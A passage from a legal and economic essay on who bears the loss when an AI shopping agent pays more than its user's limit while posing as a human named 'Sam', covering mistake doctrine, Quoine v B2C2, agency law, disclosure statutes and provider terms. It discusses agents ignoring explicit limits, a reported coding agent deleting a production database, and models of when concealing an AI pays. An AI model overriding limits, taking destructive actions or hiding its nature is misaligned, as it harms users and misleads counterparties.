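2. The mistake made the exchange materially worse for Dana.
3. Dana does not bear the risk of the mistake.
4. Enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or Lee had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

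The California Supreme Court applied this rule generously in *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001). A car dealer meant to advertise a 1994 Jaguar for $25,995, but the newspaper printed that price beside a 1995 model, for which the dealer wanted $37,995. Donovan, who didn't know of the error, offered to pay the advertised price. The court held that this made a contract but let the dealer cancel it. The price was 32 percent too low, the dealer would have lost more than $9,000 on the car, and Donovan would have received a $12,000 windfall. The dealer's carelessness in not checking the advertisement did not bar relief, because section 157 denies it only to people who fail to act in good faith and deal fairly.

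Dana can point to some similarities. Dana too relied on an intermediary that got a price wrong. The program exceeded the limit by 28 percent, and the same court had released a builder from a bid 28 percent too low. Dana could also object before anyone paid or shipped anything, which would leave Lee free to sell the lens to someone else.

But Donovan stood to gain a windfall, and Lee may not. If such lenses sell for about $1,150, Dana gets a lens worth the price and Lee gets no windfall, so the exchange is hard to call unconscionable. If they sell for $900, Dana has a better argument, though $250 is still a modest loss.

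The kind of error matters too. In the builder's case, *M. F. Kemper Construction v. City of Los Angeles* (1951), someone had left a $301,769 item out of the bid. The court distinguished such clerical errors from errors of judgment. Someone who copies a figure wrongly ends up with a deal they never meant to make, unlike someone who judges badly. Dana's case has features of both, because the program valued the lens at $1,150 but Dana never meant to pay that much. If a fault deleted the limit, the error would look clerical. If the program's own reasoning led it to make one more concession, the error would look like poor bargaining.

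Dana also has to overcome section 154, under which people bear the risk of a mistake if they know that their information is limited and go ahead anyway. Dana let the program close the deal without showing Dana the final price. If the provider had warned about overspending, Dana took that chance knowingly. A court may also assign Dana the risk if it finds that reasonable in the circumstances.

Dana would therefore probably lose at $1,150, but would probably win if the program had mistakenly offered $11,500, because Lee would then have had reason to know something was wrong.

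### *Quoine v B2C2*

Lee read every message, so we can easily ask what Lee knew, but in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), nobody on either side was reading messages.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its own program placed about 98 percent of the market-making trades, which keep a market supplied with offers to buy and sell. B2C2 also traded there, using software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software based its prices on the other orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for selling one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoins.

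The software ended up selling at that price because of a series of failures:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether.
2. By April 19, few orders were left on the exchange, so B2C2's software began using its fallback price.
3. The exchange's system calculated that two customers who were trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it.
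4. The system automatically bought ether for those customers at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's.

In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for about 309 ether. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake because they never thought the exchange would let them trade so far from the market price.

#### The majority

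Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They held that the programs had made binding contracts even though no human knew of the trades or their terms beforehand.

They also held that the customers' mistake was of the wrong kind because it was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. They relied on *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats thinking they were old. A seller who merely notices that sort of mistake and keeps quiet can still enforce the sale. By the same reasoning, a Singapore court would probably not let Lee undo the deal just because "Sam" didn't say it was software.

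Even a mistake of the right kind would not have helped Quoine unless B2C2 knew or should have known about it. Since nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades, the majority looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. They asked whether he knew, or a reasonable person in his position would have known (constructive knowledge), that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price. They also asked whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also count.

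Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he heard about the breakdown only afterwards.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the trades. The majority called this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs without a final check of the terms.

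#### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the majority's test required unrealistic foresight, because Boonen would have had to predict these particular trades or know in advance that every trade at his fallback price would be an error.

Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", would instead have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was clear from Boonen's own reaction, an email to Quoine the morning after the trades with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". No outsider had acquired rights in the bitcoins, so the court could reverse the trades without harming anyone else.

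The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards. That reply is fair if the legal question is whether B2C2 was honest at the time of the trades, but less convincing if the question is whether anyone should keep 3,092 bitcoins that no rational trader would have paid.

#### Why the test fits a language model badly

The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had typed the number 10, so a court could ask him why he chose it. Gilbert + Tobin note that an airline can be said to intend the ticket prices its software sets, because the airline programmed the software.

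Nobody typed $1,150 into Dana's program. Engineers trained its language model on a great deal of text, and the model generates each reply from the patterns it learned and the conversation so far. This process usually includes some randomness, so the same chat could end at a different price on another day. Removing the randomness would make the model deterministic, but a court still couldn't examine the engineers' thoughts about Lee's lens, because they had none.

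Dana is the closest to a programmer here, because Dana wrote the instruction. The majority's test can partly cover Dana, since it also counts the knowledge of a person who leaves a program running to exploit a mistake. But Dana didn't know what was said in the chat. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Mance's test suits a language model better, because it depends only on the deal and the surrounding circumstances. Dana would still have to pay $1,150 under this test, since a reasonable person would see an ordinary price. The test would matter if Lee had also used a program and the two programs had agreed on $11,500 overnight. Mance would then let Dana cancel, whereas the majority's approach would not help, because no human would have had the knowledge that Dana needs to prove.

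### Whether Dana knows what the program read

The same problem arises when Lee makes the mistake. Suppose again that Lee types $150 instead of $1,150 and Dana's program accepts at once. If section 10 of UETA doesn't let Lee cancel, Lee would have to rely on section 153 and show that Dana had reason to know of the error. Dana was at work and knew nothing, but the program had just compared eight similar lenses, all priced above $1,000.

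If "Sam" were a human agent, section 5.03 of the Agency Restatement would apply. Under that section, a principal dealing with outsiders has notice of facts that the agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. The rule has exceptions for an agent who acts against the principal and for one who owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret. Prices of similar lenses are clearly material to buying a lens, so Dana would have notice of them and Lee could cancel.

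Not all of a human agent's knowledge passes to the principal. If Dana's agent Sam had once read a novel in which a character called Lee mistypes a price, Dana would not have notice of the plot. This limit matters more for an AI agent, because its model was trained on far more text than any person could read.

If the program is a tool, section 5.03 doesn't apply, and Dana might keep a $1,150 lens for $150 by leaving the bargaining to software and not looking. Mik reports that DeMott thinks imputing knowledge could simplify litigation and reduce the legal effects of AI's opacity. Mik is wary, because a court might then hold a user to facts that the system could have inferred but didn't. The rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and knowledge is difficult to extract from a neural network's weights, the numbers it adjusts during training.

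A court could meet much of that objection by distinguishing what the program read while shopping for Dana from what the model absorbed in training. The listings it opened for Dana are few, they concern this purchase, and the provider's log may record them, so it seems fair to treat Dana as knowing what they plainly show. If the training material counted too, nobody could say with confidence what Dana would be deemed to know.

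### Laws that require disclosure of an AI

Legislators have begun to require disclosure directly. The broadest rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation, in force since July 27, postponed other parts of the Act but kept that date, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that the amendment deferred only certain parts of Article 50. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) states that the transparency duties apply whatever an AI system's risk category.

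The delay concerned labels on AI-generated content. Existing providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* sets out the duty that would matter to Lee, which is in article 50(1) and covers AI that interacts directly with people. Vonk's *When your agent promises something that is not true* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

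The American laws are narrower. California passed its bot law, section 17941 of the Business and Professions Code, in 2018. Utah passed its statute in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. Maine also passed one in 2025.

| Law | Who must disclose | Trigger | Penalty | Effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 50(1) | The provider, through the system's design | A person interacts directly with an AI, unless that is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | None stated |
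| California, section 17941 | Anyone who uses a bot to deal online with a person in California | Intent to mislead about the bot being artificial, so as to deceive the person about the content of the messages and encourage a purchase or sale | None of its own, but up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law | None stated, though a court may order restitution under the unfair competition law |
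| Utah | A supplier in a consumer transaction | The consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with an AI (some licensed professionals must disclose unasked) | Up to $2,500 per violation | None stated |
| Maine | Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with a consumer | A reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act | None stated, though consumers who buy and lose money may seek restitution |

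Other recent state laws cover companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Neither is aimed at programs that negotiate sales.

These laws would give Lee little help against Dana. The European duty falls on the provider, so Dana would not break it by using a program that doesn't disclose it is an AI. In California, Lee would have to prove an intent to mislead, which Dana didn't have. The California statute also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, which may not describe an account that Dana mostly operates personally. The Utah and Maine laws apply to businesses dealing with consumers, and Dana is an individual shopper.

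None of the four laws makes a contract void because someone failed to disclose an AI. *Donovan* suggests that an American court would apply ordinary contract law in that situation. A California statute required car dealers to sell at the advertised price, and dealers who broke it risked their licenses. Donovan argued that the statute prevented the dealer from canceling for mistake. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that such a statute leaves ordinary contract law in place unless the legislature intended to replace it.

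But the same court used the statute to decide what Donovan could reasonably expect. Because dealers had to honor their advertisements, a reader could take one as a firm offer. Lee could make a similar argument wherever the law requires bots to identify themselves. A chat partner who doesn't do so is presumably human, so silence begins to look like a claim to be human. The argument is strongest in the European Union, where the duty applies regardless of intent and whether or not Lee asks.

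### When the AI buys from a business

Most of these laws are written for cases where a business uses the AI and a consumer needs protection. A shopping agent reverses those roles. If Dana's program had bought the lens from a camera shop, the shop would not have known it was dealing with software.

For that purchase, the shop could not rely on Utah's disclosure duty, which falls on suppliers, or on Maine's, which protects consumers. California's law is wider because it protects "another person", which the statute defines to include companies, and covers purchases as well as sales. The shop could therefore invoke it, but would still have to prove the intent to mislead.

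Article 50(1) refers to natural persons, meaning human beings, whether or not they are consumers. A clerk who answers a shop's messages should therefore be told that the buyer is using an AI. If the shop's own software answers, there is nobody to tell. Coverage thus depends on how the shop is staffed, which is odd if the purpose is fair dealing but makes sense if the purpose is to prevent people from mistaking machines for humans.

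### Sites that ban unidentified bots

Businesses can fill the gap with their own terms, a possibility the August 2026 ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* left open. *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to expressly ban automated agents in their terms, with clear account rules and a conspicuous way for customers to consent.

A ban of this kind is usually a promise by the user to the site. Breaking it gives the site a claim for any loss it can prove, and a serious breach may justify closing the account. But a breach doesn't by itself undo a purchase. The loss may be hard to prove, because a store that sells a lamp at its listed price got its asking price. Sheridan and colleagues recommend keeping records of warnings, evasion and disruption, which would help a store show other kinds of harm.

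In *Quoine*, an exchange tried to cancel trades without a clear right to do so. The court treated each user's contract with the exchange as separate from the trades between users. Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". Quoine had warned in a risk statement elsewhere on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this gave it no right to do so. A site that wants to reverse purchases by undeclared bots therefore needs to state that power in the terms its users accept. A store that sells its own goods can also reserve the right to reject an order before shipping.

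Misrepresentation may give a store a better way to undo a purchase than the breach does. If an AI agent identifies itself to the store's computers as an ordinary browser with a human user, it makes a false statement. The ban is evidence that the store would have refused the order if it had known the truth. To undo the sale, the store would have to refund the price and take the goods back, so it would seldom do so for an ordinary item like a lamp. It might well do so for concert tickets or a limited run of sneakers, where it wants to choose who gets them.

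The seller on a marketplace is usually someone other than the marketplace itself. If Dana broke the marketplace's ban, Dana broke a promise to the marketplace, and Lee ordinarily can't sue on it. But the ban could still help Lee, because a seller on a site that labels bots and forbids unlabeled ones has good reason to think that a person is typing from an unlabeled account. Failing to disclose a program there is therefore more misleading than it would be on a site without such a rule.

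## When the loss can be passed to the provider of the AI

Even if the sale requires Dana to pay Lee the full $1,150, Dana may be able to recover some or all of it from the company that supplied the program. That depends on Dana's dealings with the provider. Lee may also want to sue the provider, because it has money and "Sam" does not.

### Whether the provider owes Lee the price

A provider is the buyer if it buys for itself, but Dana's provider was never going to own the lens. Stern and Greenwood point out that some payment companies already act as the "merchant of record" and take on part of the liability for what another business sells. A shopping service could similarly buy the lens from Lee in its own name and resell it to Dana. The $900 limit would then concern only Dana and the service.

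The provider might instead be Dana's legal agent, since a company, unlike software, can be one. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives examples of how the provider's role varies. An airline's program that books a customer a flight under $300 works for the airline, so the customer is the counterparty. A coding tool that updates someone's blog works under that person's name, and according to the paper this involves no agency relationship. In a third example, an invented company called LitAI, which uses software to pitch authors' manuscripts to publishers, is the author's agent and is responsible for everything the software does. The software can't be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests above LitAI's.

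Dana's provider resembles LitAI if it runs the program on its own computers, follows Dana's instructions for a fee, and bargains under a name that isn't Dana's. If a court accepted that comparison, the provider would be liable to Lee under the ordinary rule that an undisclosed principal's agent is a party to the contract. Lawyers could easily miss this because Lee has never heard of the provider. At $850, Dana and the provider would both owe the price. At $1,150, Dana might owe nothing for lack of actual authority, and the provider could be the only buyer bound by the contract.

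The provider would deny that it was anyone's agent. It might compare itself to a phone company, which carries a customer's bids for a deal without becoming a party to it. That comparison works fairly well for an assistant that acts through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's did, but less well for a service that composes the bids on its own servers. The provider's terms might also say that it is not an agent, but under section 1.02 of the Restatement, the parties' label does not settle the question. Stern and Greenwood expect a court to look at both the terms and how the customer set up and used the program.

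A human agent who buys under a false name is still the person the seller dealt with. If the provider was the agent, "Sam" was its false name and Lee was dealing with the provider, even though the provider could argue that Lee never relied on its credit.

Control is a bigger obstacle for Lee. An agent must act under the principal's control, and Dana can tell the program what to buy but can't tell the company how to run its service. Judges may also hesitate to make a provider a party to every purchase in which its program fails to name the user. Lee would probably lose this argument against most consumer services today, but it is strong enough that Lee's lawyer should raise it. The argument would fail if the program had written "I'm buying this for Dana", because Dana would then be a disclosed principal.

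### A provider with a stake in the sale

Suppose the marketplace pays the provider 5 percent of every purchase, and the provider has tuned the program to close deals instead of walking away. Dana doesn't know about either. Under the "shadow principal" argument, the provider is a second, hidden principal, because the program was serving the provider's interests as well as Dana's. Lee could then try to collect the price from the provider.

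This argument fits poorly with the definition of agency, since a principal needs an agent and software is not one. Profiting from a sale also doesn't make someone the buyer. For example, a real estate broker earns a commission only if the sale closes, but the broker isn't buying the house.

The hidden commission helps Dana more than Lee. If the provider is Dana's agent, section 8.02 of the Restatement forbids it from taking a benefit from an outsider through its position. *Agents Aren't Agents* says a disloyal agent may have to give up the secret profit, compensate the principal for losses, and forfeit its fees for the period of disloyalty. The commission on $1,150 is $57.50, and Dana could claim it even if the lens was worth the price.

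Disloyalty would be hard to prove. The program might have overspent because of a fault, poor testing or deliberate steering, and Dana could not tell which without the provider's records. Several companies may also have shaped its behavior, because one may train the model, another host it, and a third add its own instructions.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological goals. It reasoned that this could deceive consumers who expect objectivity. A shopper who expects a program to look for a good price could make a similar complaint about a hidden commission, but the proposal does not settle whether such a commission would be deceptive.

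### What the terms of service leave to the user

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make the user responsible for what a Dot does and for "transactions made on your behalf". The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give the Dot, and must set appropriate limits, review its actions, monitor accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider.

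Dana's lawyer could use some of this wording against OpenAI. "Authority", "instructions" and "on your behalf" are terms from agency law, so the clause that makes the user responsible might also help show that the company agreed to act for the user. OpenAI would answer that the clause refers to Dots, which are software, not to the company.

OpenAI's general consumer terms, effective January 1, 2026, send disputes to individual binding arbitration, a private process that replaces court. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, says in its summary *Terms of Use ROW* that users can opt out in writing within 30 days of creating an account. Users must also cover OpenAI's costs arising from their content or policy violations. ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Warranties and Limitation of Liability* describes the cap on OpenAI's liability as very low regardless of the harm.

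Meta's Muse pays through Link, a checkout product from the payments company Stripe, which creates a single-use card for each transaction. The British version of Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* makes users responsible for their purchases, "and not Stripe". According to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout*, Link covers lost or damaged items and price drops, and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. It doesn't insure against overspending, but a user could get the money back by returning the item, although a used lens from a private seller may not be eligible for the returns guarantee.

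Circle, which offers digital-asset wallets for AI agents, puts the risk on users more broadly. Its *Agent Platform Terms of Use* make them responsible for everything their agents do or fail to do on its platform.

The provider's terms bind only the people who accepted them. Lee did not, so the cap and the arbitration clause would not ordinarily limit any claim Lee might have against the provider. The provider might then seek reimbursement from Dana. A principal normally reimburses an agent for authorized spending, but Dana had not authorized this purchase. Dana's instruction to buy a lens for at most $900 also hardly violates a usage policy.

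### Whether the provider owes an agent's duties

Stern and Greenwood argue that if the provider is the customer's agent in law, it owes the customer fiduciary duties. The most useful duty for Dana would be to stay within actual authority, because the provider would owe Dana for losses from ignoring the $900 limit. An agent must also use the skill it claims to have. A company that advertises its program as a capable negotiator might therefore breach that duty if the program can't follow a simple price limit.

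Some providers already describe themselves as agents in their terms. Stern and Greenwood think this can be sensible, because courts understand agency and customers may trust a company that accepts some fiduciary duties. They expect other providers to prefer being independent contractors, because an agent's duties are so demanding. But that label may not free a provider from those duties, since an independent contractor can also be an agent, as a lawyer in private practice is for a client.

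A provider can also accept that it is an agent but narrow its duties by contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* cites a 2007 case, *National Plan Administrators v. National Health Insurance*, for the view that courts generally uphold such terms if the principal consents. The paper adds that users of large platforms routinely consent without real bargaining power. Statutes protect the clients of some human agents from this. California, for instance, licenses talent agencies and forbids them from splitting fees with the employers they negotiate with. No comparable statute covers most of the work that AI agents do.

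Contract terms still have limits. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal's consent excuses disloyal conduct only if the agent acted in good faith, disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly. A vague sentence about "partners" would probably not excuse a hidden 5 percent commission. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code also invalidates terms that excuse a company's own fraud or willful injury. These limits don't cover an accidental malfunction, so the terms protect a provider much better when its program merely overspends than when the provider secretly profits from the overspending.

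Without an agency relationship, Dana would need to show that the provider broke a promise in its contract or misled Dana in its advertising. Negligence is a weak alternative, because many states bar negligence claims between parties to a contract for purely financial losses.

### Whether the provider can blame the machine

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, which added the section, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Baker Botts.

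The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with the argument that the statute now bars, and gave Air Canada's failed attempt as an example. The enacted text expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared courts would also exclude. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case.

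In a California dispute, Dana's provider therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the model raised the price on its own. It could still argue that Dana turned off purchase approvals or that her instruction was unclear. Because the statute covers people who "used" AI, it may also stop Dana from blaming the program if Lee sues. But it would not turn an unauthorized deal into a contract, because arguing that "Deal" exceeded the program's authority is different from arguing that the software, not Dana, caused a harm.

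At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson similarly promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that if a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). He added that companies had described systems as escaping human control, but audit trails later showed that the systems were following instructions.

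That reasoning fits Dana's case imperfectly, because the program did what Dana had told it not to do. Brinsa describes a more extreme example from April 2026, involving a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Despite explicit safety rules, the agent used a credential it found in an unrelated file to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its rules but never exceeded the access people had given it. Dana's program likewise ignored the limit, but it could pay only because Dana had connected a card. Both Dana and the company that built the program therefore contributed to the loss.

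Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his earlier positions were narrower. In 2024 Ferguson, then one of several commissioners, opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to break the law. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. On that record, the FTC would be more likely to pursue a provider that advertised a spending limit its program often ignored than one whose program overspent once. Dana could not sue under the FTC Act, because only the agency can enforce it.

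### Whether the payment was unauthorized

Dana might try the bank first, as OpenAI's terms suggest. Federal law caps consumers' losses from unauthorized payments, often at $50, but both main statutes define "unauthorized" in ways that hurt Dana's claim.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the regulators' official commentary, the exclusion applies to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the consumer's permission, and the consumer is fully liable for those transfers.

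Dana probably loses however a court classifies the program. If the program is a tool, Dana started the payment, and if the provider started the payment, it used a card Dana had given it. Dana also received a lens, and had told the program, but not the bank, about the $900 limit.

Under the Truth in Lending Act, whether a credit card holder must pay for someone else's charges depends on whether that person had authority to use the card. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the cardholder had to pay, because someone who voluntarily lends a card gives the borrower apparent authority to use it, even beyond a private spending limit. Dana's facts are similar, but a court would first have to decide whether the provider was the borrower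 or whether there was no borrower.

If a stranger had stolen Dana's money by planting text that made the program send it to them, Dana would have a much better argument that the payment was unauthorized.

Some stores want to settle the matter by contract. Target's terms, for example, describe an AI agent's purchases as "authorized by you" (The Machine Herald, 2026). Courts have not yet ruled on how the payment statutes apply to such purchases. Target's wording could help show that a customer gave permission, but it cannot remove any rights the customer has under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, because the act does not let consumers waive them.

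### The $250 from start to finish

Suppose a court has held Dana to the sale, and Dana pays by credit card and uses a $20-a-month service. The dispute might go as follows.

1. Lee receives $1,150, ships the lens and has no further part in the dispute.
2. Dana asks the card issuer to reverse $250. The issuer refuses, because Dana gave the program the card.
3. Dana asks the provider for the $250. The provider replies that users are responsible for transactions under its terms.
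4. Dana brings a claim in arbitration, or in small-claims court if the terms allow it, and argues that the provider was an agent and had to obey the limit.
5. The provider argues that Dana lost nothing. A used lens keeps its value, so if it would resell for $1,150, Dana's loss may be zero. If it would fetch $1,000, the loss is $150, and Dana can prove the full $250 only if it is worth $900 or less.
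6. If Dana wins, the cap limits the award.

Consumer software terms commonly cap a claim at $100 or the fees the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If Dana proved a $250 loss under such a cap, the amount Dana could recover would depend on how long Dana had subscribed.

| Months of fees at $20 | Fees paid | Cap | Dana recovers | Dana bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $100 | $100 | $150 |
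| 6 | $120 | $120 | $120 | $130 |
| 12 | $240 | $240 | $240 | $10 |

For someone who has subscribed for at least 12 months, the cap barely affects a claim this small. Dana is more likely to lose before the cap matters, by failing to prove that the provider owed an agent's duties or that the lens was worth less than its price. If the program had overspent by $2,500, the same subscriber would still recover at most $240.

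## Incentives to disclose and supervise, and the means of doing both

Few people will go to arbitration over $250, so for most users the rules on who bears the loss matter before any dispute, when someone decides whether an AI agent will disclose that it is software and whether a person will check its deals.

### When hiding the AI pays

Suppose the app has a switch that makes the program disclose what it is. If Dana cares only about money, leaving the switch off pays when

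*g* > *p*(*s* + *f*)

- *g* is the average gain from hiding the AI, such as a lower price. A deal that the seller later cancels counts as no gain.
- *p* is the chance that the seller discovers the AI and acts on it.
- *s* is what the deal would have been worth to Dana with the AI disclosed, which Dana loses if the seller cancels.
- *f* is the fine.

Suppose hiding the AI gains Dana $60 on average, sellers discover one hidden AI in ten, and *s* is $50. With no fine, the expected cost of hiding it is 0.1 × $50, or $5, so Dana does better by hiding it. A $2,500 fine raises the expected cost to 0.1 × $2,550, or $255, so Dana does better by disclosing it. Any fine above $550 would be enough.

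This assumes that regulators impose a fine after every discovery. If they did so after only one discovery in 100, the expected fine per discovery would fall from $2,500 to $25, and the expected cost of hiding would be $7.50. To deter Dana, they would have to impose fines after at least 22 percent of discoveries.

The right to cancel is a weak deterrent by itself. Dana gains an average of $60 per deal even with one in ten falling through, so each deal that stands saves Dana about $67. Without a fine, sellers would have to discover and cancel about 57 percent of these deals before disclosing became more profitable.

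| Term | Rules that raise it | Rules that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| *g*, the gain from hiding | A site's ban on bots, since a disclosed program gets no deal there | The rule that lets a buyer stay unnamed, since Dana can disclose the AI without revealing who is paying |
| *p*, the chance of discovery | Platform labels, and court orders to produce the provider's logs | Short retention periods for chat records |
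| *s*, the value lost | The right to cancel for misrepresentation | The requirement that the misrepresentation influenced the sale |
| *f*, the fine | Statutory penalties for failing to disclose | Exemptions for private shoppers, and the need to prove intent |

For a private buyer, *f* is close to zero under the disclosure laws now in force. Often *s* is zero too, because Lee can't cancel a sale at the full asking price just because the program didn't disclose that it was an AI. Dana would leave the switch off if money were the only concern.

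Dana never saw a disclosure setting, because the provider chose the default. If sellers discover one hidden AI in 10,000 chats, they will probably never catch Dana, but every month they will catch about 100 cases from a provider that runs a million chats. That favors putting the duty to disclose on providers, as the EU AI Act does.

### How hiding the AI weakens the user's own defense

Hiding the AI can make it harder for the user to escape an unexpected result, a disadvantage that the formula leaves out. Where article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law applies, whether the user can escape depends on what the counterparty knew or should have known. A shop that receives an order for 40 tripods has more reason to suspect a mistake if it knows that an AI agent placed the order than if it thinks a person typed it. The American rule on unilateral mistake has the same effect where it depends on what the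 other side had reason to know.

For a shopper, this cost is small. If errors of $250 occur in 1 percent of purchases, they cost an average of $2.50 per purchase. If disclosure would let Dana escape half of them, Dana gives up $1.25 per purchase by hiding the AI, far less than a $60 gain. But for a company whose software makes a $200,000 mistake once in every thousand orders, the same chance of escape is worth $100 per order, which is more than the company gains by hiding the AI.

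### What disclosure costs in practice

Experiments can measure *g*, and an early one found it to be large. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent.

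Later tests found smaller effects. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, report an experiment in which a Chinese freight platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the chance of a response by about 11 percent. Interjections and filler words raised it by more than 5.6 percent, and results improved even when the chatbot used them after disclosure. A provider could therefore obey a disclosure law and recover some of the lost business by making its program sound more human.

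Schanke, Burtch and Ray found no evidence that disclosure affected trust in a voice agent. They used an investment game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another.

A seller's AI that openly identified itself also did well in a large trial. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On 20 websites with staffed chat, 11.26 percent of the visitors who engaged with Javo bought something or became a customer lead, compared with 11.20 percent for the sites' own staff. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo. The trial shows that a disclosed AI can match human sellers, but it did not include a version that hid the AI, so it does not show how much better an undisclosed one would have done.

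Labels may matter less once people recognize AI without them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, a difference too small to matter. But at least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Lee, who took "Sam" for a person, would have learned from a label that Sam was an AI.

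In the same experiment, one group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and to conceal its aim. Their views moved by only 6.3 points. This suggests that, in bargaining, sellers may benefit more from knowing a program's goal than from knowing that it is a program.

The evidence closest to Lee's chat comes from Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. They put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, with real money at stake. Any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, so only the label could produce a difference between the two.

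In groups with both labels, players whom the others saw as AI earned about 18 percent less per round, £0.725 compared with £0.879. Exclusion from deals explained 29 percent of the gap, and worse terms explained the rest. When players labeled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

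Some groups read that the AI was acting for a human, which might have led them to treat it better, but it made little difference. The gap was £0.148 per round in those groups and £0.160 in groups that read it was acting for itself, though the test could not quite rule out a modest effect. Dana should still not expect "I'm an AI assistant buying for Dana" to get the same price as "I'm Sam."

The 18 percent is a share of the gains from a deal, not of the price. Suppose Dana would gain $100 from a purchase if Lee thought the program was a person and $82 if Lee knew it was software. If sellers discovered and canceled one in ten deals made by undisclosed software, hiding it would still bring Dana $90 on average. Disclosure would bring more only if sellers canceled more than 18 percent of those deals.

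A three-player game with American volunteers is only a rough guide to a used-lens sale, and *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that other research on human and AI counterparts has had mixed results. The loss from disclosure is therefore uncertain. But a program probably does lose something by disclosing that it is an AI, and private buyers face few legal consequences if their programs don't disclose it.

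### When checking the AI pays

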